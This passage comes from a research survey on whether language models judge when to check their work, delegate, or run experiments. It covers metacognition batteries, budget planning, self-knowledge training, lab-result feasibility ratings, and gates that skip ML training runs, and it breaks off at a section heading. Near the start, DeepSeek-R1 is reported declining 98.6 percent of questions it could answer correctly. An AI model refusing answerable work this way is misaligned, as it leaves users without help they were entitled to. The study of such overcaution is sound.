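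Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 98.6 percent of the questions directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84.7 percent directly and took a hint on 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 declined 98.6 percent, although it had answered every question correctly in four of the battery's other five parts.

In the other parts, the models could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The score is the rate of withdrawing wrong answers minus the rate of withdrawing right ones. Sonnet scored highest, at 39.4 percentage points. Several Gemini models scored near zero because they kept almost all their answers. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet can monitor its answers but doesn't use this ability when choosing whether to take a hint.

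The hint task can't support that conclusion because it is too easy for Sonnet. Sonnet earned 91 percent of the available credit, so answering directly was nearly always the right choice. Even perfect use of the three options would have added only about 5 percentage points. The task is better for detecting needless caution, such as R1's, than for testing whether a strong model asks for help when it needs it.

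**Planning under a budget.** In Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's *TRIAGE* (2026), a model sees about 30 problems at once and has a budget of half the tokens it previously used to attempt them all. Before solving anything, it must choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each. The scoring program then applies the plan to the model's earlier attempts:

η = (V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random)

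V is the number of right answers the model's plan yields, V_random is the average for a random order, and V_oracle is the best possible result for someone who knew the outcome and length of every earlier attempt. If a random order yields 8 right answers on average, the best plan 14 and the model's plan 11, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model's plan did worse than a random order.

Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average score was 0.10 when only the total budget was enforced. It fell to −0.60 when the limits for individual problems were enforced too. Under those limits, a model got no credit for a problem if it had allotted even one token fewer than its earlier attempt used, and any unused tokens were lost.

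The −0.60 mostly reflects poor forecasts of solution length. The random orders in the comparison don't have to set limits, so they never lose an answer to a limit that is too low. The plans scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases even when the pool contained only problems the model had already solved. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems closed 57 percent of the gap between the two scoring methods. A model given a tight limit might also write a shorter solution, which scoring from old attempts cannot capture. The 0.10 is therefore the better measure of whether models know which problems are worth attempting, and it is only a tenth of the way from random to perfect.

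Extended reasoning improved accuracy more consistently than it improved planning. It did help planning in a variation that included unanswerable science questions. With extended reasoning, the ten models tested both ways left 47 percent of these questions out of their plans, compared with 26 percent without it. Training for reasoning often makes models less willing to abstain on single questions, so seeing many problems together, with a limited budget, may encourage them to skip the unanswerable ones.

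### Does a good score predict good decisions about checking?

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Sixteen models first answered questions in eight subjects, which identified each model's weak subjects. They then worked on 597 tasks that each combined two subjects. They could answer each part without help, use a tool or pass it on. Wang measured how often a model answered a part in one of its weak subjects without help and got it wrong.

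This happened 60.0 percent of the time when the models had no extra information, and 60.5 percent when they could see their own scores in each subject. Adding instructions on how to act on the scores reduced the rate to 51.4 percent. When outside software enforced the decision instead, the rate fell to 14.3 percent.

The last figure overstates how well the software did, because a part it passes to a helper can't count as a failure, even if the helper gets it wrong. With helpers who were right about half the time, the share of successes still rose from 37.3 to 47.5 percent, which is a useful gain. More importantly, giving the models accurate information about their weaknesses made no difference until they also had instructions for using it.

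Wang also reports that a model's self-knowledge score did not predict its failures once the analysis accounted for its accuracy. But the score is only the gap between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it doesn't measure whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A measure of that ability might still predict good decisions.

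Cacioli tested whether models that were better at withdrawing wrong answers were also better at choosing when to answer without help. The correlation across the 20 models was 0.17, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.57, so the two abilities could be unrelated or fairly closely linked. Another limitation is that each model saw each question only once.

Predicting success is only part of deciding whether to check. A model that correctly gives its repair a 30 percent chance of working still has to judge whether the available tests would expose the fault. Most of these studies don't test that judgment. The Delegate Game partly does, because the model has evidence of how reliable its teammate is. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but they were worse at choosing which questions to delegate.

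A good score therefore suggests that a model could choose well what to check, but not that it will. A poor score is more informative, because a model that can't distinguish its likely failures from its likely successes has little basis for that choice.

None of these studies includes models from the second half of 2026, and the earlier results are too mixed to predict confidently how those models would do. Newer models generally did better in the Delegate Game, but on the part of Cacioli's battery designed to test calibration, larger GPT-5.4 models were better at withdrawing wrong answers, larger Qwen models were worse, and size made almost no difference among Google's Gemma models.

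### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to judge their own knowledge of trivia. They asked each question in one session and, in another, asked whether the model knew the answer. The reward was:

| | Said it knew | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

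If only accurate self-reports had been rewarded, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrong and reporting no knowledge. The extra point for a right answer removes that incentive. The training method makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the model toward the changes that scored best.

Park and colleagues measured discrimination with

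d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the model's right answers that it said it knew, and F is the share of its wrong answers that it said it knew. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A score of 0 means the self-reports contain no information about whether an answer is right, and a model with H at 69 percent and F at 31 percent scores about 1.

Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's d′ from 0.29 to 1.02, and four other small models reached 0.89 to 0.94. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. These scores are only roughly comparable because the larger models answered far more of the questions correctly, and d′ doesn't correct for skill at the task.

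The improvement carried over to a different prompt. When instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, Qwen2.5-3B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 78.1 percent of questions, up from 59.9 percent before training. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions improved by 12 and 7 percentage points. Park and colleagues also report gains on other sets of questions and in other languages.

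Their test on newly learned facts is less convincing. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about invented events, then trained its self-knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that its self-reports drew on what it had learned and not just on whether a topic was familiar. But the self-reports were accurate 48.97 percent of the time, down from 53.92 percent before the self-knowledge training. The model got 48.91 percent of the questions wrong, so reporting that it knew none of the answers would have been almost exactly as accurate. The higher d′ seems to come from the very few questions it reported knowing.

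All of this training concerned simple facts. Park and colleagues leave open whether a model can learn to judge what it can do, for example whether it will complete a long chain of reasoning or a task that requires tools.

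## Can models tell which laboratory results are predictable without the experiment?

SciPredict is the most direct test of whether models can tell when a question needs an experiment. Models predict a laboratory result and rate how feasible it is to predict that result without running the experiment. Sehwag and colleagues took the 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 31, 2025, so that the 15 models tested would not have learned the results in training. They also turned off web search so that the models could not find the papers and look up the answers.

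Specialists wrote each question from a paper, describing the set-up and measurements but leaving out the result. For comparison, a separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in or near their own fields.

### The questions and the rating scale

One question is about white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys. To measure social tolerance, researchers scattered apple pieces in a small area and counted how many monkeys fed there together. They also gave the monkeys puzzle boxes that took one to three steps to open. The model has to choose among four outcomes, and the correct one is that white-faced capuchins were both less tolerant and worse at the puzzles. Someone who knows that brown capuchins tolerate others close by while eating and often use tools could well guess this.

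Another question is about a thin-film lithium niobate device that uses a voltage to control light. Researchers set its operating point and measured how far its output drifted in 16 minutes. Such devices were already known to drift, and to drift faster under stronger light. But the question asks for the drift in decibels, and only answers from 7.2 to 8.8 count as right. General principles don't give that number, so a prediction would probably have to start from measurements of a similar device.

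After answering, the models and experts rated their confidence, the question's difficulty and its feasibility, each from 1 to 5. A feasibility rating of 1 means "impossible to answer without practical experiment" and 5 means "very feasible to answer without practical experiment".

### Accuracy of models and experts

The models got between 14 and 26 percent of the questions right, with Gemini 3 Pro doing best, and the experts got about 20 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the experts got 27 percent right, about what guessing would give with three or four options, and the models got 20 to 36 percent. On questions with numerical answers, the experts got 9 percent right and no model got more than 16 percent.

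A written explanation counts as correct only if it meets every point on a checklist, and the checklist for one question about dopamine and fear in mice has seven points. With partial credit, the experts' score on written answers rises from 22 to 36 percent. A low score can therefore include partly correct predictions, and how predictable a result is depends on how much detail the answer must include.

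Missing knowledge explains little of the models' poor accuracy. The specialists who wrote the questions listed background facts that should help with each prediction, and 12 of the 15 models could recall more than 90 percent of these facts when asked directly. Adding the list to the question still raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models became less accurate when they wrote their own list instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 22.6 percent right with no list, 26.9 percent with the specialists' list and 19.2 percent with its own.

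The models seem to have had the facts without identifying which ones mattered. That would also make it hard for them to judge whether a result can be predicted, which depends on how far the relevant facts narrow it down. However, the specialists chose their facts after reading the result, so their lists may have contained hints.

### Accuracy at each feasibility rating

The next table gives the percentage of right answers at each feasibility rating, with the number of questions in brackets. The models' figures are averages over three runs without the list of background facts.

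| Own rating | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (65) | 10 (15) | 5 (10) | 0 (fewer than 1) |
| 2 | 6 (135) | 21 (123) | 21 (207) | 9 (64) |
| 3 | 12 (49) | never used | never used | 16 (31) |
| 4 | 27 (107) | 31 (142) | 28 (160) | 23 (301) |
| 5 | 76 (49) | 25 (125) | 14 (23) | 34 (7) |

The experts' accuracy rises at every step. The models also did worse at the bottom of the scale: GPT-5.2 was right on 9 percent of the questions it rated 2 and 23 percent of those it rated 4, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar drop. But those two were less accurate on questions they rated 5 than on those they rated 4. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models stay near 20 percent whatever rating they give, which slightly understates the difference at the bottom of the scale.

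The AUROC, calculated from the counts in the table, is 0.83 for the experts, 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.54 for the other two models, barely above the 0.5 expected from random ratings.

Even this small signal could come from the format of the questions. The models gave much lower ratings to questions that asked for a number, which were also the ones they most often got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's average rating was 2.5 for these, compared with 3.9 for multiple choice and 4.2 for written answers. A rule that gave every numerical question the same low rating and every other question the same high one would have an AUROC of 0.57 with GPT-5.2's or Claude Opus 4.5's answers and 0.59 with Gemini 3 Pro's. None of the three models did better than this rule. The same rule would give the experts an AUROC of only 0.60, so they must have been judging something about the experiments themselves.

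Some models hardly varied their ratings, which limited how well the ratings could separate predictable results from unpredictable ones. OpenAI's o3 gave 384 of the 405 questions a rating of 4, and Gemini 3 Flash gave about 400 of them a 4 or 5.

But a narrow range of ratings doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.5's result. It gave about half the questions a 2, and its average rating of 3.0 was close to the experts' 2.9. It was about as cautious as the experts overall but much worse at choosing which questions to be cautious about. Telling a model to give lower ratings would not fix that.

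### The experts' ratings also predict when models are right

All 15 models were most accurate on the 49 questions that the experts rated 5, getting between 28 and 48 percent of them right. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 12, 19, 15, 27 and 48 percent as the expert rating rose from 1 to 5. The experts' ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for its own ratings, so the experts' ratings are a better guide to which of its predictions to trust.

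Some questions were clearly easier for the models than others, but the models' ratings largely failed to reflect this. Their low AUROC therefore can't be explained by all the questions being equally unpredictable for them.

An expert's rating is only a rough guide to what a model can predict. On the questions the experts rated 5, the experts were right 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 less than half the time, so the model would often need an experiment where the expert would not. This comparison favors the experts because they picked these questions as ones they could answer. On the 200 questions the experts rated 1 or 2, the model was right about 17 percent of the time and the experts 5 percent, though lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may account for much of the model's success.

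### How strong is the evidence about the experts?

The experts' accuracy of about 80 percent at the top rating is based on only 49 questions. They answered 37 correctly at first and 39 after reading the background facts. The 95 percent interval for the first result runs from about 62 to 85 percent.

Accuracy was also high only at the top rating. The experts got 73 percent of the questions rated 4 wrong, though these are supposed to be fairly predictable too. On all questions rated 4 or 5, they were right 42 percent of the time. Even at a rating of 5, about one prediction in four was wrong. By the value-of-information rule, an experiment that settled such a question would still be worth running if it cost less than about a quarter of the loss from a wrong answer.

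The experts' confidence ratings were much less informative than their feasibility ratings. They were right on only 6 of the 20 questions where they were most confident in their answer, and the AUROC for confidence was 0.62. This is odd, because someone who thinks a result is very predictable and has just predicted it should also be confident. The published counts don't explain the difference. Each question had only one expert's rating, so we can't check whether a second expert would have agreed. I would want the result repeated with several experts per question before relying on the exact figures.

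The experts may also have had access to information that the models did not. One question asks for a statistic from collisions of gold nuclei in a particle accelerator, with an accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. The expert answered 0.4, citing the result of an earlier phase of the same experiment, and rated the question very feasible. The answer refers to particular figures in earlier papers, which suggests that the expert had them at hand. This prediction relies on a recorded measurement as well as on reasoning, so a model without web search could make it the same way only if it remembered the measurement.

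### Would a different prompt or a newer model do better?

The models rated feasibility in the same response as their answer, after explaining that answer. Arguing for a prediction may make a model more inclined to call the result predictable. A fairer test of whether a model can decide when to run an experiment would ask for the rating first, since a researcher has to make that decision before knowing the result.

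Sehwag and colleagues first released their results in January 2026, and even the newest of the 15 models they tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) are now old. Across the 15 models, accuracy correlated (0.46) with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Current models reason much better, so they would probably predict more of the results correctly.

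It is unclear whether newer models would be better at judging which results are predictable. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model in the study, but its ratings were no more informative than those of Claude Opus 4.5. Testing newer models would also require new questions, because papers from 2025 may now be in their training text. A model that remembers a result could correctly rate the question as easy to answer without being able to judge whether the result of a new experiment is predictable.

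### Judging whether a claim is feasible

*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) uses "feasible" in another sense. The model has to label each scientific claim feasible or infeasible, based on whether the claim fits with established knowledge and whether experiments could support or refute it.

The same case can be feasible in one sense and infeasible in the other. The claim that a machine will run forever without energy is infeasible in the second sense because it contradicts established physics. But the result of testing the machine is very feasible to predict, because the same physics implies that the machine will stop. A good score on one task is therefore not evidence of a good score on the other.

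The study is still useful here because it separates the description of an experiment from its result. Mohammadi and colleagues gave five models a claim either alone, with descriptions of relevant experiments, with the outcomes of those experiments, or with both. They took the descriptions and outcomes from the paper behind each claim. These are the percentages of claims that the models labeled correctly in Matter-of-Fact, a collection that includes both feasible and infeasible claims:

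| | Claim alone | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Four of the five models were 5 to 14 percentage points less accurate after reading descriptions of the experiments without the outcomes. A description of an experiment doesn't reveal whether the claim is true, so ideally their accuracy would have stayed about the same. With only half of the descriptions, all five models were less accurate than with all of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 48 percent.

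Results on a second collection, REASONS, suggest why. REASONS contains only claims that the scientific literature supports, so a model that always answered "feasible" would get every one right. Descriptions of experiments raised GPT-4o's score on this collection from 79 to 98 percent, and the other three models whose accuracy fell on Matter-of-Fact also improved. The descriptions probably made these models more likely to call any claim feasible. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly suggest that models give too much weight to a resemblance between the claim and the experiment, even when the experiment doesn't properly test the claim.

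They also conclude that outcomes generally help, but the evidence for that is weaker. Compared with the claim alone, outcomes changed accuracy on Matter-of-Fact by −2 to +4 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The Matthews correlation, which also measures how well the labels match the truth, fell for all five models.

Knowing the outcomes helped surprisingly little. With them, all five models scored between 64 and 66 percent, which may mean that the extracted outcomes often didn't settle the claim. The models also had to choose one of two labels and couldn't answer that the evidence was insufficient, so the study can't show whether they noticed when a description of an experiment lacked a result.

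## Can models predict machine learning experiments well enough to skip some?

In machine learning research, an agent can write a new training program in minutes and then wait hours to find out whether it works. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say one run on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past data science competitions, can take up to nine hours. Agents therefore have many more ideas than they can test.

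Suppose an agent has 16 ideas that each take five hours to test, or 80 hours in total. An agent that can reliably pick the three most promising needs only 15 hours. But if it wrongly ranks the best idea tenth, it will never test that idea. Unlike testing a bad idea, which produces a poor score, this mistake is hard to discover because the discarded idea has no result. By the cost-benefit rule for checks, skipping runs is worthwhile only if the computing time saved is worth more than the good ideas lost.

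### Predicting how much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They started from middling solutions to eight small competition tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes to these solutions and wrote the code for them. Half of the requests asked for changes that would improve the score, and half for plausible changes that would worsen it. Dropping 19 ideas with failed runs or unusable predictions left 269 measured outcomes.

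Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It ranges from 0, if the two are unrelated, to 1, if they rise and fall exactly in line.

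| | R² | Slope | Right direction | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is an estimate of what an agent would gain by running only the idea that the model ranks highest. The estimate assumes that predicted and actual changes follow bell curves with correlation r. Under that assumption, an idea whose predicted change is z standard deviations above the average prediction will, on average, have an actual change r × z standard deviations above the average actual change.

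If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. The highest of ten predictions is likewise 1.54 standard deviations above the mean prediction on average. Opus 5.5's predictions correlate with actual results at r = √0.49 = 0.7, so the idea it ranks highest averages 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations above the mean in its actual result. Choosing by prediction therefore achieves 70 percent of the improvement that choosing the best idea would, and this share equals √R² for any number of ideas.

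Both gains are measured relative to the average idea, not the current solution. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the best of ten improves the solution by 1.04 standard deviations and the top-ranked one by 0.58, only 56 percent as much. The actual changes also don't follow a bell curve closely. Most were near zero and a few were very large, so the gain from ranking depends heavily on whether the model predicts those few.

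On a task about predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column for whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a slight decline. On the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra had to propose a change that would lower the score, and it suggested constraining the initial classifier ten times more strongly. Opus predicted a decline of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ, so an agent that followed Opus's prediction would have discarded a good idea.

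Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. R² could be lower in ordinary research, where an agent normally chooses among ideas that are all meant to help. These may be harder to tell apart than the tested ideas, some of which a model had designed to fail.

### Do the models underestimate large changes?

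The slope in the table shows how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger. It is below 1 for all five models, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ.

Someone using the predictions has to reason in the other direction, from the prediction to the likely result. In that direction the error is reversed, and the larger predicted changes were somewhat too large. The average actual change for each 1σ of predicted change, calculated by dividing R² by the slope, was 0.80σ for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62σ and 0.72σ for the other models.

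Both statements can be true because no model predicts every large change. The ones it misses lower the average prediction for changes that turned out large, even if the model's large predictions are not too small. If a forecaster had an R² of 0.49 and its predictions were right on average at every level, its slope would be 0.49, lower than Opus's 0.61. Scaling up Opus's predictions to correct the apparent underestimate would make them worse.

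More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the remaining error comes from random variation in training that no model could predict.

### Choosing between two programs

Zheng and colleagues gave models a simpler problem, predicting which of two complete programs would score higher. Their 18,438 pairs came from 895 agent-written programs for 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose correctly 61.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8 percent.

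The models were more accurate when given more information about the data. On a smaller set of pairs, accuracy was 56.7 percent with only the task and the code, 59.0 percent with statistics about the data, and 61.3 percent with a written report explaining what the statistics implied. A program had to analyze the data to produce that report, so this method replaces a long training run with a short empirical check, not with reasoning alone.

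The model's accuracy fell to 31.1 percent when it had to pick the best program from a longer list. Some drop is unavoidable because a longer list has more wrong choices, but the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the true one was also low, at about 0.23. Small errors in comparing pairs of programs can add up and lead the model to choose poorly from a longer list.

Modest accuracy was still useful inside an agent. Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent, which has a model predict which candidate programs will perform better, uses the model's stated confidence to decide which to discard, and runs the rest. It converged six times as fast as an agent that ran every candidate, and its results were 6 percent better.

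### Predicting the next result in a project

Researchers usually have results from earlier experiments, and *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), includes a prediction test that gives the model such results. In the main benchmark, a model or a human expert designs a series of experiments on a machine learning problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The prediction test used 1,173 of these experiments, from 120 projects on four problems. The model read the problem, the earlier experiments with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted its score.

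The error measure, mean absolute scaled error, divides each prediction's error by the average change between earlier scores in that project. Suppose the earlier scores were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62. They changed by 0.04 and then 0.02, an average of 0.03. If the model predicts 0.65 and the result is 0.665, the error is 0.015 and the scaled error is 0.015 / 0.03 = 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions don't dominate the average.

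Always predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. To find out how low the error could go, the researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training. The scores varied enough between repeats that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have an error of at least 0.211.

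Newer models generally predicted better, and the error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule's error and the minimum, bringing their own error to roughly 0.41. If progress follows the particular S-shaped curve that Jaffe and Sherburn fitted, models would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

No people took the prediction test, so it doesn't show whether models forecast better than experts. The main benchmark does compare models with experts, by scoring how little computing time a researcher needs to match the best expert attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came next at 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, which would mean equal efficiency. Besides prediction, the benchmark scores reflect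 how well the models design experiments and interpret results.

Records of earlier experiments can improve predictions more than the choice of model does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 predict the effect of changes in five research settings. Adding records of past experiments from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models did better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

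Reading recorded results can replace some new experiments, but someone has to run the original ones first. Producing the full collection of records, which covers nine settings, took 171,862 hours of computing on high-end chips.

### A predictor and a gate

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides, program by program, whether to use a prediction or a real run. *MLE-World* describes a small predictor, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, which they trained on the logs of 497,056 program runs. It works with an agent that drafts, repairs and improves programs for competition tasks. Each step goes as follows:

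1. The agent writes several candidate programs, usually four.
2. For each one, the predictor reads the code, the available software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit.
3. It predicts what kind of error will occur, if any, followed by the text the program will print, its validation score, and whether it will produce a file to submit.
4. The agent uses these predictions to choose, revise or combine the candidates into one program.
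5. A gate decides whether to run that program. If not, the agent continues as though the predicted output were real.

The confidence score comes from the first part of the prediction. The predictor assigns a probability to each of 82 outcomes, one of which is "no error", and its confidence p_max is the largest of these. If it gives 70 percent to "no error", 20 percent to one type of error and 10 percent to the rest, p_max is 0.70. The gate runs the program if

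p_max < γ

The threshold γ is 0.50 for programs predicted to finish. For those predicted to crash, γ is 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent chooses among candidates. A higher threshold means more real runs, but programs that crash typically do so within seconds, and the run reveals the exact error. Two rules override the threshold. The system always runs a program with a new best predicted score, since the final submission needs a real result, and it never runs one predicted to exceed the time limit.

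On 1,700 new programs, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9 percent of the time. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, a version of DeepSeek-V4, matched it 41.1 percent of the time, and copying the output of the most similar program in the training logs was right 28.0 percent of the time.

The next table compares the full system with an agent that has no predictor and runs every program it writes. Each figure is an average over three 12-hour attempts at each of 17 tasks. The score is the percentile the final submission would have reached on the competition's leaderboard.

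| How the agent uses the predictions | Score, no gate | Score, gate | Hours running programs, no gate | Hours running programs, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor, runs every program | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Revises one candidate repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Compares candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Merges candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
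| Takes the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Takes the best score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

With the gate, the agents spent 37 to 52 percent less time running programs than the agent that ran everything, and all five had higher average scores. Most of the score differences are small compared with the variation between tasks, so the evidence that the gate saves time is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. In a separate comparison, an agent that ran all four candidates at every step and kept the best reached only 45.0 after 11.9 hours of running programs.

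### What does the predictor contribute?

Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding programs that would fail. Without a predictor, about 84 percent of the programs the agent ran crashed. Ko and colleagues also compared ways of picking one of four programs at each of 153 points in earlier projects. A random pick scored 10.9 on average, and a random pick from the programs the predictor expected to work scored 16.4. Picking the program with the best predicted score raised this only to 17.1, while running all four and picking the one with the best real score gave 19.8.

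Predicting a crash often only requires working through the code. The predictor added little when it had to judge which of two working programs would learn better from the data, which is closer to forecasting an experiment. It was also weakest on programs that ran out of time, matching the real output in only 46 percent of cases. These failures waste the most time when missed. In an earlier set of trials, they took up half of the time that the agent without a predictor spent running programs.

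The gate's confidence score may contribute less than the design suggests. On the new programs, requiring a confidence of 0.90 to skip an expected success would have saved 68 percent of their running time, and 15.5 percent of the predictions for skipped runs would have been wrong. The chosen threshold of 0.50 would have saved 99.6 percent, with 17.8 percent wrong. At that setting, the gate hardly ever runs an expected success because of low confidence, so most real runs of these programs must come from the rule about new best scores.

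Ko and colleagues compared the confidence gate with one that gave each program a 50 percent chance of being run, subject to the same overriding rules. The confidence gate used 19 percent less running time and scored about the same. They conclude that it matters which runs the gate skips, but they did not make the two gates run the same number of programs, so the confidence gate may have saved time just by running fewer.

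The comparison with the ordinary agent also favors *MLE-World* because its predictor was trained on logs of about half a million runs on the same 17 tasks. An agent without such logs would have a weaker predictor. On three tasks left out of training, the *MLE-World* predictor matched the real output 53.3 percent of the time, which was still more often than the DeepSeek model, at 42.1 percent.

### Which run would teach the most?

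A model can predict results well and still be unable to identify which of its predictions are unreliable. The tests by Bansal and colleagues and by Jaffe and Sherburn can't measure that ability, because the models gave only a single number with no estimate of uncertainty.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and estimated the chance that the result would pass it. A separate agent then attempted all of the experiments, including those the models ranked last, so that a low ranking wouldn't keep a good idea from being tested. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always predicting the pass rate on the other papers. Four models were overconfident on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident.

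Choosing the most informative run takes a third skill, because an uncertain result is not always worth knowing. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) draws on a standard measure of this, expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a question after seeing the result:

Information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

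A gate based only on how uncertain an experiment's result is can give the same score to a useful run and a useless one. Suppose a researcher thinks a new training method is equally likely to work or not. One run is so noisy that it has a 50 percent chance of showing an improvement in either case. Another has a 90 percent chance of showing one if the method works and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The forecast for both runs is a 50 percent chance of improvement, but the first provides no information about the method, while the second provides about 0.53 bits.

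It is less clear whether current models can make this choice. Kanke had each model rank its five experiments and compared its first choice with the one that three auditing models judged most valuable. The two matched 38 percent of the time, against 20 percent for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95 percent interval −8 to 15). The auditors had also seen the results, which may have influenced their judgments.

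An agent can sometimes run a small pilot experiment instead of choosing between a full run and none. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a model that selects which program to run next, and one version can run pilots first. A pilot takes less compute than a full run and still provides a new observation, but a change that helps on a small scale may not help on a large one.

Choosing runs only for their predicted gain can leave an agent without information it needs later. Wang and colleagues leave open how to balance immediate improvement against learning for future decisions. In the strongest human attempts in *TasteVal*, the experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. An agent that ranks runs by predicted improvement would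 almost never choose a repeat, because a repeat is unlikely to produce a better solution.

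## Do models notice when an experiment has not settled the question?

After running an experiment, an agent has to decide whether the result answers the question or more evidence is needed. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) tested this in *SciResearch-Eval* with a standard laboratory problem, in which the agent measures how well a material conducts and stores heat. The agent fits a simulator to its measurements, but in many tasks the simulator leaves out something that affects the sample. The fit can then look very good even though the values it gives are wrong.

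### The measurement task

A heater warms the front of a plate, the back cools in air, and thermometers record the temperatures. The agent must report the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how fast its back loses heat to the air. For each property, it gives a range it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. It starts with data from one experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater power, the duration and the thermometer positions. It also has a simulator of heat flow through a plain one-piece plate and a program that finds the property values that best match the data.

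The sample is itself a simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. It can include any of four effects that the agent's simulator lacks: conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, radiation from the front, and heat loss through the sides. Other tasks have different problems, such as simulator settings that are too coarse. About 30 percent of the tasks are controls, in which nothing is wrong. Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times.

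### Why a close fit can give a wrong value

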